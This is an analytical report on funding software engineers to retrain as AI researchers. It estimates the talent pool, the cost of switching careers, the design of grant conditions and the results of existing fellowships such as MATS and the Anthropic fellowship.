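In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) looked for machine-learning researchers in IT consultancies, which build and run software for other companies. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, paid for the study, which aimed to find people who could work on AI safety.

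The team screened 2,121 organisations and kept 403 that offered machine-learning services. These firms had 3.27 million employees on LinkedIn. The median estimate is that 1,121 of them, or about one in 2,900, had machine-learning research skills, with an 80% interval of 252 to 3,165. The paper's discussion says about one in 10,000, which doesn't match its totals. To qualify, someone had to be able to train a model like GPT-2 from scratch, turn a written method into working code, and work out why a training run had gone wrong.

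About half of these people worked at firms with fewer than 1,000 employees, though such firms had only around 1% of the staff. The search found nobody at 126 of the 403 firms. A funder recruiting from consultancies should therefore begin with small specialist firms, where a few per cent of the staff may already be able to do the work.

#### How reliable the count is

Schons and colleagues classified millions of CVs by combining keyword searches with ratings from three language models. They tested the combined classifier on 585 CVs that people had rated. It identified 79% of the qualified people and rejected 92.6% of the others.

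Those error rates are a problem because qualified people are rare. If the classifier wrongly accepted 7.4% of 3.27 million employees, it would add about 240,000 unqualified people to fewer than 900 qualified ones. Schons and colleagues therefore start with an assumption about how common researchers are at firms of each size and adjust it using the classifier's results. They assume an average of 10% at firms with fewer than 100 employees and 0.1% at firms with more than 10,000. Under these assumptions, a person the classifier accepts has about a 54% chance of being qualified at a small firm, but only a 1% chance at a giant one. The estimates for giant firms therefore depend heavily on the starting assumption. For many of those firms, the team also had only keyword counts.

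The method gives implausibly low counts for AI laboratories. It found 9 researchers among Anthropic's 2,000 employees. Schons and colleagues attribute this to starting assumptions designed for consultancies and to the lack of language-model ratings for Anthropic. The assumptions are probably the bigger problem, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had those ratings and the method still found only 96 and 237 researchers, out of about 6,500 employees each. Even the strictest of the three language models had classified 397 people at OpenAI as researchers.

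The instructions also have the language models exclude engineers who make code run faster on AI chips or maintain training systems, unless those engineers also design models. This leaves out many useful people, because many research engineers do this work, and it is the work software engineers are best prepared to do.

The estimate of 1,121 could still be too high or too low. The starting assumptions may suit consultancies much better than they suit Anthropic. The narrow definition pushes the count down, but a slightly too generous assumption about the giant firms would inflate it by hundreds of people.

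#### The three-day trial

The same team also tested what firms could do in practice. They approached 97 firms, more than half of them outside the 403, and reached 47. Twenty applied, and eight took part in a three-day trial. Six of these charged their usual rates, which ranged from $45 to $350 an hour, and two worked for free. Each firm supplied the equivalent of two full-time people. They had to add an unlearning method, which removes chosen knowledge from a trained model, to an existing research codebase and test whether it worked.

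Two machine-learning researchers graded the results. Three firms scored above 90%, two received a conditional recommendation, and three failed. AI agents failed all 16 attempts, but they used models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than today's.

Five passes out of eight is encouraging, but the trial tested firms that had already come through an application and an interview, and the firms could choose whom to put forward. The result is therefore weak evidence of how an average engineer would do. The most capable firms could carry out an experiment well, but even they preferred an outside researcher to set the goals and direct the research. More training in coding would not fix this reliance on someone else's research taste. If the fund's grantees are similar, each group of them will need a senior scientist.

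#### Skill and the capacity to learn

Schons and colleagues counted people who could start work immediately, whereas the fund would pay people to learn. In 2015, their classifier would almost certainly have rejected Tom Brown, whose CV showed eight years of web startups. Thousands of other web developers with similar CVs would never have become good researchers. A CV search can't distinguish people like Brown from the rest, so its count is better treated as a rough minimum for the number of people who could switch.

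People who already have the skills may also be the wrong ones to pay, because employers are competing for them and many could move into AI research without a grant.

### From 20 million developers to a plausible pool

The table starts with JetBrains' count of professional developers and narrows it in three steps. Each percentage applies to the number in the row above.

| Step | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
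|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional developers worldwide | 20.8 million | 20.8 million | 20.8 million | Measured by survey |
| Have relevant experience | 14% = 2.9 million | 14% = 2.9 million | 14% = 2.9 million | Measured in India only |
| Could learn research engineering in about six months | 0.5% = 14,600 | 2% = 58,200 | 5% = 145,600 | Assumed |
| Would leave their job for the grant | 5% = 730 | 10% = 5,800 | 20% = 29,100 | Assumed |

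The 14% comes from JetBrains, which estimates that 355,000 of India's 2,569,000 professional developers do some machine learning. This is a crude measure of relevant experience, because it counts some developers who only use models other people built and leaves out web developers like Brown and systems engineers who have never worked on a model. India may also differ from other countries.

Schons and colleagues' results give a rough check on the third row. If one in 2,900 of the world's professional developers already had research skills, there would be about 7,100 such people. For each of them, the low estimate then assumes that about one other developer could learn the work, the middle estimate assumes seven, and the high estimate assumes about twenty. Seven seems plausible, given how many people at Anthropic and OpenAI came from other fields, but no study has tested it.

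Engineers' willingness to leave their jobs is equally uncertain and will vary by country. A grant of $100,000 is less than the median developer earns in the United States, but much more than most developers earn in India. Recruiting worldwide would therefore bring in more applicants, although many would need visas or have to work far from their supervisors.

A fund that recruits only in the United States has a much smaller pool. Applying the middle percentages to 1,717,800 developers gives about 480 people, fewer than half the 1,000 the fund wants. The high percentages give 2,400. A government that recruits only its own residents should probably plan a smaller programme or offer more money.

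The middle worldwide estimate of 5,800 people is large enough, but the fund would have to find and recruit about one in six of them. It would also choose some of the wrong people, because CVs are a poor guide. Results exist for only two small groups, both of which had already been through a demanding selection. About half of Eastman's cohort received offers from OpenAI, and five of the eight consultancies passed at least conditionally.

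If those success rates carried over, 500 to 630 of the fund's 1,000 grantees could do research engineering after training. If only 730 suitable people existed and the fund found a third of them, the number would be about 250. Reasonable low, middle and high estimates are therefore 250, 500 and 630.

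## Setting the payment and its conditions

An American software engineer who takes the $100,000 grant can expect to lose roughly another $100,000 by trying to become an AI researcher, before counting any higher pay afterwards. That loss is large for a household but very small compared with what frontier laboratories pay. A funder therefore needs to know why engineers who could do the work haven't already moved, and whether $100,000 would change their minds.

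### What a switch costs one engineer

The table estimates the average cost of trying, before tax, for an engineer on the US median salary.

| | No grant | With the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Salary forgone for a year | $136,000 | $136,000 |
| Employer benefits forgone, such as health insurance | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Grant | – | −$100,000 |
| Six months' job search after failure, 50% × $68,000 | $34,000 | $34,000 |
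| Lost seniority after failure, 50% × $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| **Average cost** | **$200,000** | **$100,000** |

The 50% chance of failure comes from the middle estimate that half of the grantees could do research engineering after training. The value of the benefits and the loss of seniority are both assumptions. For the loss of seniority, the assumption is that an engineer who returns to software after a year away earns 5% less for three years.

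For the attempt to pay off on average, the half who succeed must each earn $200,000 more than they would have in software, for instance $40,000 more a year for five years. Without the grant, they would each have to earn $400,000 more, or $80,000 a year over the same period.

A flat $100,000 grant is worth least to the best-prepared people. Someone who earns $350,000 a year running large systems at a big technology company would give up $250,000 in salary alone. A developer who earns $30,000 in a lower-wage country would gain $70,000 even if they learned nothing, so the fund will get many applicants who mainly want the money. Matching old salaries would remove this bias, but at an average of $250,000 each, the fund could pay only 400 people. Adjusting the grant by country would cost less than matching salaries. Anthropic, for example, pays its fellows $3,850 a week in the United States and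 £2,310 in Britain, where the pay is about a fifth lower at October 2026 exchange rates.

### How the grant compares with other pay

Some existing programmes pay less than the fund would, and others pay more. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, offered $15,000 for twelve weeks in summer 2026, along with housing and meals. According to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, an Anthropic fellow receives just over $65,000 in four months.

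Pay at the laboratories is much higher. The average of $106,920 a month that Kabir reports for Anthropic includes stock and covers all employees, not only researchers. OpenAI's British accounts show an even higher average. IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, puts the 2025 pay of 110 employees at £87 million plus £168 million in shares, an average of £2.3 million each, up from £1.1 million the year before.

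| | Pay | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| MATS fellow | $15,000 for 12 weeks | $65,000 |
| The fund's grantee | $100,000 for a year | $100,000 |
| Median US software developer | $135,980 a year | $136,000 |
| Anthropic fellow | $3,850 a week | $200,000 |
| Average Anthropic employee, third quarter of 2026 | $106,920 a month | $1.28 million |
| Average OpenAI employee in Britain, 2025 | £2.3 million a year | $3.1 million |

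A newly retrained research engineer would probably earn less than the averages in the last two rows. The largest packages go to established researchers, and two-thirds of the British figure is shares, whose value could fall. The calculations below therefore also use a more cautious guess of $500,000 a year for a newcomer.

Besides the stipend, Anthropic spends about $15,000 a month on each fellow's computing, nearly as much as it pays the fellow. A full year on these terms would cost $380,000 per person, so $100 million would support about 260 people, before counting supervisors' pay.

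### Whether the laboratories' offers make the grant unnecessary

If a frontier laboratory pays ten times as much as a software job, an engineer with a reasonable chance of being hired there shouldn't need a grant. An engineer who tries without a grant and fails loses $244,000: $156,000 in salary and benefits, $68,000 while looking for work, and $20,000 from lost seniority. One who succeeds and spends three years at Anthropic's average pay gains about $3.4 million. So trying is worthwhile, on average, for anyone with at least a 7% chance of success. The grant lowers this threshold to 4%.

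On these figures, the grant changes the decision only for engineers whose chance of success is between 4% and 7%. Those with better odds would try anyway, and those with worse odds would still do better to stay where they are. If a newcomer earns $500,000 instead of $1.28 million, the thresholds rise to 21% without the grant and 12% with it. In both cases, the most promising engineers would try without the grant.

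Evidence from the top of the market also suggests that money mostly moves researchers between employers. 宁明亮 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, cites figures showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, despite making some of the highest offers in the industry. According to Kabir, one researcher whom Meta recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion left after a year.

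However, those people were already researchers when Meta hired them. The fund is meant for people who aren't yet qualified, and the threshold calculation generously assumes that they know their odds, don't mind risk, and can find $244,000. Few people with a mortgage would accept a 93% chance of losing that much for a 7% chance of $3.4 million. Banks are also unlikely to lend them the money, since they can't secure a loan with the hope of a job at Anthropic.

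Research on student debt suggests that a shortage of cash can outweigh good long-term prospects. In *Constrained After College* (2011), Jesse Rothstein and Cecilia Rouse studied a highly selective American university that replaced the loans in its financial aid with grants in the early 2000s. They compared students before and after the change, with unaided students as a control for other trends. An extra $10,000 of debt raised graduates' starting salaries by about $2,000 and made them about 5 percentage points less likely to work in government, education or a non-profit organisation. Over a career, $10,000 is a small sum for such graduates. Rothstein and Rouse think that difficulty borrowing explains the result better than a dislike of debt. If so, an engineer might turn down a year of low pay even when the likely rewards are large.

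Money may also be the wrong remedy. An engineer without publications or a known employer in AI may never get an interview, and a recognised programme can help by vouching for them. Others may lack a mentor. MATS has trained 446 people with just over 100 mentors in four years, and at the same ratio the fund's 1,000 grantees would need more than 220 mentors. Scientists who change fields meet similar obstacles. The Research on Research Institute's *Why researchers change direction* describes the influence of professional networks and limited local capacity. AI research also needs a lot of expensive equipment. In Physics Today's *The promises and perils of a mid career pivot*, a physicist credits unrestricted money with making a change of field possible, but adds that needing expensive new equipment would have been a barrier.

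A funder could tell these explanations apart by randomly assigning suitable applicants to receive money alone, a supervised place alone, both, or neither. If the laboratories' offers are already enough, all four groups will move into research at about the same rate. If lack of money is the barrier, money alone will raise the rate, especially among applicants with few savings. If mentors or places are scarce, a place alone will raise it more than money alone. The effect of credentials is harder to isolate, because a place at a well-known programme provides both teaching and a name for the CV. Giving some people the same mentors without the programme's name would help to distinguish the two.

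The fund could collect some useful evidence at almost no cost. It could ask applicants how many months they could live on their savings and whether they had already applied to a laboratory. It could also ask existing programmes how many qualified people they turn away. A programme that rejects hundreds of capable applicants because it has too few supervisors would gain more from adding supervisors than from raising stipends.

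### Why extra money can raise pay instead of headcount

The effect of spending more on research depends on how easily new people can enter the field. Economists measure this with an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. If a 1% rise in researchers' pay brings in 0.5% more researchers, the elasticity of supply is 0.5. Supply is inelastic when this number is low.

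Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, sets out the problem with a simple identity. Spending on researchers, E, equals their number, N, times their average wage, w:

E = N × w

If the number of researchers, N, can't change, all extra spending, E, goes into higher pay, w. With an elasticity of 0.5, employers who spend 10% more get 3.2% more researchers, each paid 6.6% more. With an elasticity of 2, they get 6.6% more researchers, each paid 3.2% more. For small changes, the share of extra spending that pays for additional researchers is the elasticity divided by one plus the elasticity.

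If the fund gave its $100 million to the laboratories to hire researchers, it would add less than 1% to researchers' total pay. That total would be $12.8 billion a year if the 10,000 people in frontier research earned Anthropic's average.

| Elasticity of supply | Researchers added by $100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 26 |
| 2 | 52 |
| Unlimited supply at current pay | 78 |

Average pay across all the laboratories is probably lower, since the 10,000 include researchers at six Chinese firms. At $500,000 each, the fund could pay for at most 200 people. It might train 500 capable engineers with the same money, so paying for training still looks much better than paying for jobs.

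#### American evidence on scientists' pay

In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Austan Goolsbee, an economist at the University of Chicago, tested how much of the US government's research spending goes to higher pay. He compared federal spending with the earnings of scientists and engineers in a large household survey. The data ran from 1968 to 1994, according to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999).

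Between 1980 and 1984, a defence build-up raised federal research spending by 11% relative to the size of the economy. According to Romer, Goolsbee estimates that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' by 5%. If the government had spent the whole increase on physicists, a 6.2% pay rise would have left enough for only 4.5% more of their work. Goolsbee concludes that estimates that ignore this rise in pay may overstate the benefits of research spending by 30% to 50%. Companies without government contracts also have to pay the higher wages.

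The pattern across occupations supports the explanation. According to Forbes ASAP, pay rose for aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, who did a lot of defence work, but not for mining, civil, industrial or chemical engineers, who did little. But a defence build-up also increases orders for aircraft and weapons, which would raise the same engineers' pay without any extra research. Some of the effect Goolsbee attributes to research spending may therefore come from production.

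Other economists find that public research spending encourages private research spending instead of displacing it. *Federal R&D funding boosts productivity for the whole economy*, an article by one of them in the Cobb County Courier, estimates that each additional dollar of federal non-defence research spending leads to an extra 20 cents of private research spending. Some of that 20 cents could be higher wages, so the estimate doesn't refute Goolsbee.

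Supply also responds more in the long run, because higher pay attracts students who qualify years later, and AI has drawn in newcomers unusually fast. 宁明亮's figures show Anthropic's research staff growing by about 150% a year, well above the 50% that its vacancies suggested. They also show that the median researcher there had been at the company for 0.8 years. Growth alone could explain this, since a group that grows by 150% a year has a median tenure of about 0.76 years even if nobody leaves. Some of Anthropic's hires came from rival laboratories, so its growth overstates how elastic supply is for the whole field.

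#### Paying for supply

Romer concludes that governments should pay to train more scientists and engineers instead of subsidising the companies that employ them. One of his proposals was a portable fellowship of $20,000 a year for three years of graduate study. The government would offer fellowships to a random selection of promising school-leavers, for example from the 100,000 or more who pass an advanced calculus exam each year, and see whether the offer made them more likely to study science. Funding about 50,000 fellowships at a time would cost $1 billion a year. Romer does not estimate how many more people would study science as a result.

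As American universities expanded their doctoral programmes between 1986 and 1995, the number of science and engineering doctorates rose from about 12,500 to 19,000 a year, according to Romer's data. Foreign students accounted for 4,500 of the extra 6,500. A fund that accepts applicants from any country can therefore probably grow faster than one restricted to residents.

The fund would pay for more engineers to move into research, but there would still be too few supervisors. If 250 researchers each supervised four grantees and spent a total of half a day a week on them, they would together lose 25 person-years of research, worth $32 million at Anthropic's average pay. Raising supervisors' fees would mostly draw them away from other programmes or from their own work.

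Spreading the money over several years would ease the shortage. In *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) studied the US National Institutes of Health, whose budget doubled between 1998 and 2003 and then stayed roughly flat. The sudden rise and stop caused serious problems in the scientific job market, and they recommend smooth growth instead. The fund could award 250 grants a year for four years. Later groups could learn from earlier grantees, and the fund could correct its mistakes before it had spent everything. The drawback is delay, which matters a lot to a funder who expects AI to change greatly within four years.

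### How much money it takes to change a scientist's direction

The best estimates of the price of redirecting researchers come from medicine. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, examined competitions in which the NIH set aside money for research on a narrow topic, such as childhood brain tumours. He measured how closely each topic resembled a scientist's earlier publications, then looked at who applied. A scientist who applies for a distant topic gives up more familiar work for a chance at the money, so Myers could use the applications to estimate how much money makes up for a given change of topic. His calculation also accounts for scientists being less likely to enter a competition when they expect many rivals.

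*Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) estimates that scientists would need to expect roughly $4 million to change their research by 30%, which is a common amount of change in the data. Most of the competitions offered only $2 million to $3 million in total. An earlier version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the cost of moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers calls a small difference in practice, at a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

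These sums don't transfer directly to software engineers. The NIH money pays for laboratories and staff, whereas the fund's grant is personal income. A senior biologist also has a specialised laboratory to lose, while an engineer's main asset is general skills. Similarity to past work probably matters for both groups. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) shows that it affected applications much more than the amount of money did. Being in the most similar 1% had about 100 times as much effect as being at the 80th percentile.

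The fund should look first for engineers whose work is already close to research engineering. Raising the grant from $100,000 to $150,000 would cut the number of places by a third and might attract few additional people from more distant fields.

Myers also compared scientists who had submitted equally good proposals but had different chances of winning because of unrelated NIH budget limits. Winners published more, and their work moved towards the funder's topic, but both effects faded after four to five years. The effects of a one-year grant might also fade, but an engineer who joins a laboratory has a strong financial reason to remain in AI, which Myers's scientists didn't have once their grants ended. Myers also finds that the competitions may have attracted more productive scientists, enough to make up for the extra cost.

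### Conditions during the grant year

**Leaving a job.** This condition screens out people who are only curious, because they won't give up a secure salary. It doesn't screen out people who were about to resign or who expect to lose their jobs, and they have the most reason to apply. Grantees could also keep a remote job or take contracts on the side. The fund can ask for tax records and a letter from the former employer, but it will struggle to detect contract work abroad. Letting people take unpaid leave instead of resigning would remove most of the $88,000 that failure costs after the grant year, at no cost to the fund. But it would also make returning to the old job easier, so the fund should offer leave mainly to people it couldn't recruit otherwise.

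**Completing training.** A course certificate shows persistence, but not necessarily ability. AI agents can now do most coursework, and a training company that earns a fee for each graduate has little reason to fail anyone. Romer similarly worried that universities paid for each additional science degree might relabel other degrees or lower their standards, and he recommended independent exams. A suitable exam for the fund would give the engineer a training run with a hidden fault to find and explain to an examiner who had no part in the teaching.

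**Milestones.** If the fund pays monthly and stops paying people who fail a test, it can try more people. Suppose it pays everyone for two months, then tests them, and 60% pass. The average cost per person falls from $100,000 to about $67,000, so the fund can start 1,500 people instead of 1,000. If half of them are capable, and 80% of the capable people and 40% of the others pass, 600 capable people finish the year. Without the test, 500 would. The gain is modest because the test is poor, and it disappears if the extra 500 entrants are much weaker than the first 1,000.

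One drawback of milestones is that people who need to pass them choose safe projects. Someone who has to show a positive result in month eight will avoid an idea that probably won't work, although trying such ideas is much of what researchers do. The fund should judge whether an experiment was well designed, whatever its result. Someone other than the grantee's mentor should do the judging, because mentors will find it hard to end the income of a person they see every week.

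Requiring grantees to publish openly selects people willing to let strangers examine their work, and it is the easiest condition to check. Anthropic makes publication practical by having its fellows work mainly with open-source models and publicly available services, so they rarely depend on company secrets. The usual way to cheat is to publish something trivial. The requirement should end with the grant year, because frontier laboratories keep much of their best work secret and a longer requirement would stop grantees from joining them. Publication spreads improvements to every laboratory, which suits a funder who wants faster progress everywhere but not a government that wants a national advantage.

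### Conditions that outlast the money

Most of the benefit has to come after the grant year, but requiring several years of service is an unreliable way to secure it. The requirement attracts people who already mean to stay, which makes the programme look successful without showing that it persuaded anyone to move into AI research. Companies can also meet it on paper by calling almost any programming job "AI research", just as firms stretch the definition of research to claim tax credits. Romer notes that the US tax authorities rejected 20% to 30% of the research spending that companies claimed. The fund would need to look at what people actually do each year, or ask their colleagues.

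CyberCorps, a US government scholarship programme, shows the risk of tying payment to later employment. It pays for up to three years of study in cybersecurity. Graduates owe the government a year of work for each year of support, and those who don't find a qualifying job within about 18 months must repay the money as a loan. The government reports that more than 90% of graduates find such jobs. The programme didn't award scholarships by lottery, so this rate doesn't show how many would have worked for the government anyway. In 2025, a federal hiring freeze left some graduates facing repayment. The fund's grantees would face the same risk if the laboratories cut back.

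A service condition can also fail because of how it is administered. The federal TEACH programme gives grants to students who promise to teach for four years in schools that serve poor families. In 2018, the American Institutes for Research found that 63% of recipients who had begun their service period before July 2014 had had their grants converted to loans. Many had changed their plans, but others were teaching in eligible schools and had missed a paperwork deadline.

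Commitments seem to work better when people make them late. *Outcomes of States' Scholarship, Loan Repayment, and Related Programs for Physicians* (Pathman et al., 2004) compared programmes that place doctors in areas with too few of them. About two-thirds of doctors who accepted scholarships as students completed their service, compared with 45% of those who took loans that service would cancel. In programmes that signed up doctors at the end of their training or later, the rate was over 90%. Doctors who sign late know what job they want and whether their family will move, so some of the difference comes from who signs up. The fund could use this by holding back part of the grant, say $20,000, and paying it to people who are still doing research a year later.

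#### Repayment on exit

A funder can require people who leave the field to return the money. Legally, a grant with this condition closely resembles a loan that the funder forgives in return for service, but people react to the two differently. Erica Field (2009), in *Educational Debt Burden and Career Choice*, studied a lottery at New York University's law school that offered students one of two forms of aid. One group took out loans, which the school would repay if they went into public-interest law. The other group received free tuition, which they would have to repay if they didn't. The packages had the same monetary value whichever career a student chose.

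Students with free tuition were 36% to 45% more likely to take a public-interest job. When the school announced the lottery results before students had enrolled, those offered free tuition were also twice as likely to enrol. Field attributes this to a dislike of being in debt, even when someone else will probably repay it. The experiment was small, and law students may not resemble mid-career engineers. But it is the best available evidence on this choice, because it compared the two designs directly and assigned students to them at random. If the fund wants a repayment clause, it should pay the grant first and ask those who leave to repay it, rather than make a loan and forgive it later.

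Collecting the money would be difficult because a philanthropist can't use the tax system and would have to sue people, some of them in other countries. The clause would also be hardest on engineers who tried and failed, since they would owe $100,000 while looking for work. Successful grantees would hardly notice it, as the grant is less than one month of average pay at Anthropic.

Asking successful people to repay makes more sense. Suppose grantees return the $100,000 only if they later earn more than $300,000 a year. If 100 of them repay, the fund recovers $10 million and can support 100 more people. Many of those who repay would have reached a lab without the grant, so the rule tends to recover money from the grants that added least. Unlike a normal loan, it also insures engineers against failure. A funder who wants safety research could exempt people who take lower-paid work in that field.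 The main risk is that strong candidates dislike the clause and go elsewhere.

### The share of grantees whom the money moves

No study has measured additionality for a programme like this one, but the evidence supports a rough range, with Field's result in the middle. If a better form of aid raises the number of people in a career by about 40%, then 0.4 out of every 1.4 people in it, or 29%, are there because of the better form. Field compared two forms of aid of equal value, so a grant might have a larger effect when compared with no aid. The laboratories' high pay probably lowers the figure, and 30% is a reasonable compromise.

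Laboratories may hire many of the engineers even without a grant. If the frontier workforce of 10,000 grows by half in a year, the laboratories hire 5,000 people. Suppose half of them are software engineers, and all 2,500 belong to the pool of 5,800 who could do the work and would leave their jobs for the grant. Then 43% of the pool would move anyway. If a fund chose at random from the pool, its additionality, the share of recipients who would not have moved without the grant, would be 57%. If it chose nearly the same people as the laboratories, its additionality could be as low as 10%.

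In the low case, 10% of the 250 capable grantees moved because of the money, which is about 25 people. In the middle case it is 30% of 500, or 150 people, and in the high case it is 60% of 630, or about 380. The fund spends $667,000 for each of the 150 people in the middle case.

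## Running the programme and checking whether it changed careers

Most people who go through the existing paid routes into AI research seem to stay in the field. Nobody has measured how many of them would have entered it without these programmes, so a funder can't tell from the high success rates what the money achieved. The fund could measure this with its first group of grantees, which would cost very little compared with the grants.

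### How existing programmes work

Companies run residencies and fellowships for people they may later hire. MATS places its fellows with outside mentors. Coefficient Giving pays individuals to retrain on their own, as does the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small philanthropic grants, many of them for AI safety. Governments pay for degrees and apprenticeships.

| Programme | Payment | Length | Intake | Acceptance rate | Later careers |
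|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Brain residency, 2016 | Salary | 12 months | 27 | 1.2% | Research jobs, doctorates |
| OpenAI residency | About $210,000 a year | 6 months | About 30 a year | Unknown | Job offers for about half of one group |
| Anthropic fellowship | $3,850 a week | 4 months | 10–15 planned for the first group | Unknown | Over 40% of the first group joined Anthropic |
| MATS, summer 2026 | $15,000, housing and meals | 12 weeks | About 120 | 5.5% | About 80% of all alumni in AI safety or security |
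| Long-Term Future Fund, January 2022 to April 2023 | Roughly industry pay minus 30% | Varies | 327 grants for all purposes | 37% | No overall figure |
| Coefficient Giving career grants, 2022–2024 | Varies | Varies | $6.7 million in total | Unknown | No overall figure |
| UK conversion scholarships | £10,000 | One-year master's degree | 1,000 in the first round | Set by each university | Mostly unknown |
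| AI Singapore apprenticeship | S$3,500–5,500 a month | 9 months | A few dozen per group | Unknown | About 90% in AI jobs |

Companies can run these programmes most easily because they already have supervisors, chips and vacancies. Google's residents worked beside its researchers on projects they could publish, and OpenAI's residents join its teams as salaried employees. A residency also serves to assess candidates for jobs. The company chooses whom to admit and how many to hire, so the share of residents who get offers depends on its hiring budget as well as on the training.

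The fund couldn't be nearly as selective as Google or MATS. To fill 1,000 places, it would need about 81,000 applicants at Google's acceptance rate and about 18,000 at MATS's. The middle estimate is that only about 5,800 people worldwide could do the work and would take the grant.

#### How MATS chooses and trains people

*MATS fellow selection* (2026), a web analysis with no named author or publisher, gives the fullest account of MATS's admissions. It is probably internal MATS work, since it uses applicants' records and mentors' private ratings, but its details deserve some caution.

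About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026. A language model screened out those below a minimum standard and scored the rest. About 600 then applied to individual mentors, who ranked them. MATS made about 120 offers and put another 63 on a waiting list.

Software engineering carries little weight in this process. In the formula for experimental research (given on a companion page), technical skill makes up 35% of the score, and software engineering makes up 30% of that, or 10.5% of the total. Research skill makes up half of the total, and applicants whose experience is far from the mentors' topics lose 40% of their research score. A strong programmer with no research record would therefore struggle to get in. Few programmes report how many of their entrants were software engineers, but after its winter 2023–24 programme MATS planned to screen more applicants for software engineering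 ability, which suggests that some of its fellows had lacked it.

The fund should be careful about choosing people by coding test. In three groups of MATS applicants, scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relationship to mentors' later ratings. All the application data combined explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the group. Mentors rated only people whom MATS had admitted, so the test might still help screen out clearly unsuitable candidates in a wider pool, even though it doesn't help much in choosing among good ones.

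MATS gives each fellow a mentor, a research manager and $12,000 for computing. About three-quarters then continue for another 6 to 12 months with full funding. The typical fellow therefore gets 9 to 15 months of support, about as much as the fund's grantees would.

#### Grants for retraining alone

The Long-Term Future Fund is much less selective. It accepted 37.4% of applications over 16 months, or half of those it didn't reject immediately (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *April 2023*). It paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants, an average of about $37,000. These figures cover every kind of grant, including conferences and doctorates, so they are only a rough guide to its retraining grants.

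One of the grants, of $79,120, went to Jay Bailey, a software engineer with three and a half years' experience but almost none in machine learning. In *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant*, Bailey describes asking for 50%, 75% or 100% of a contractor's salary and getting 75%, plus money for tutors and computing. Bailey worked about 20 hours a week, built a transformer from scratch, and after five months had a place at MATS. Tutors, early advice from people at laboratories, and the freedom to study language models instead of specialising in reinforcement learning as planned all helped. *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* recounts how Bailey then made many mistakes but eventually found a suitable job in the field.

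Bailey's route also shows how programmes can count the same success twice, because both the Long-Term Future Fund and MATS could claim it. Such overlap is common. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go* draws on 647 profiles of alumni from nine fellowships, 21.5% of whom had done at least one other fellowship.

Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked up the results of 23 of the Long-Term Future Fund's early grants. Eleven had done as well as expected or better, six had done worse, and six could not be judged for lack of information, so the success rate was between 48% and 74%. People who had already done the kind of work they applied to do did noticeably better.

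Coefficient Giving has a similar scheme, which *Career development and transition funding* describes as support for independent study, degrees or unpaid internships, open to people at any career stage. One typical applicant in an older version of the page is a software engineer who wants three months to study information security. The scheme is small compared with the fund: Open Philanthropy's *Support for career development and transitions* reports grants of $6,725,013 for 2022 to 2024, which would pay for 67 of the fund's engineers.

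#### State schemes

Britain's scholarships helped pay for one-year master's degrees in AI or data science for graduates of other subjects, mainly women, Black students and disabled students. Universities can teach large classes, so a scheme like this can grow quickly. But students on a taught degree get little time on real training runs, and most then look for jobs applying AI in ordinary companies. A government that wants frontier researchers would need to add supervised research afterwards.

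AI Singapore, a national programme, is a closer model for the fund. It pays citizens to train for about two months and then spend about seven on a project for a company that needs an AI system. The project gives apprentices something to show employers, and the company may hire them. But most of this work applies existing methods, so a 90% placement rate in AI jobs is weak evidence of how many people could do frontier research.

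### What limits their size

The ratio of fellows to mentors over MATS's four years understates how many mentors MATS needs at once, because the same mentor can take several groups in turn. In winter 2023–24, MATS had 63 fellows and 20 mentors. In 2026 it has roughly 120 fellows and 100 mentors per group. At those ratios, a fund training 1,000 people at the same time would need about 320 to 830 mentors, or up to 8% of a frontier workforce of 10,000.

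Lowering the standard for mentors would be a poor way to find them. In a MATS survey of former fellows, 72% called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and the least useful mentors were generally those with little time or little experience. Even more fellows, 82%, said the same of their peers. Peers cost nothing extra, so the fund should at least bring its grantees together in a few places.

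Computing for 1,000 people over six months of research would cost $26 million at MATS's rate of $1,000 a week each. At Anthropic's rate of $15,000 a month each, it would cost $90 million, nearly as much as all the grants combined.

The number of jobs may be the tightest limit for a funder interested in safety. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) cites Weronika Żurek's estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026, which is more people than the whole technical safety field employs by most counts. Some of them will be the same people finishing a second fellowship. In Clay's data, 11.1% of fellows went on to another fellowship after the one he studied, which might mean they needed more training or couldn't find a job.

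80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that some safety jobs attract hundreds of applicants, but few have what the employer wants, and those few often get several offers. More newcomers of average ability would add applicants without filling the hardest jobs. The frontier laboratories could take more people, perhaps around 5,000 researchers in a year, but they too would hire only those who meet their standards.

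MATS is moving to three programmes a year. With 120 fellows in each, it would train 360 people a year after more than four years of building up staff and mentors. That is about a third as many as the fund would train, which is another reason to start with 250 grantees instead of 1,000.

### What the success rates measure

MATS says about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security, but it doesn't explain how it calculated this. The best published evidence is its 2024 survey, which 72 people answered, or 46% of the alumni it covered. Of the respondents, 49% were employed or interning in safety research and 29% were doing it independently, for a total of 78%.

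Independent research accounts for 21 of the 56 successes, but it can mean either a productive career or living on another short grant while looking for a job. A funder who counted only jobs and internships would report a success rate of 49%.

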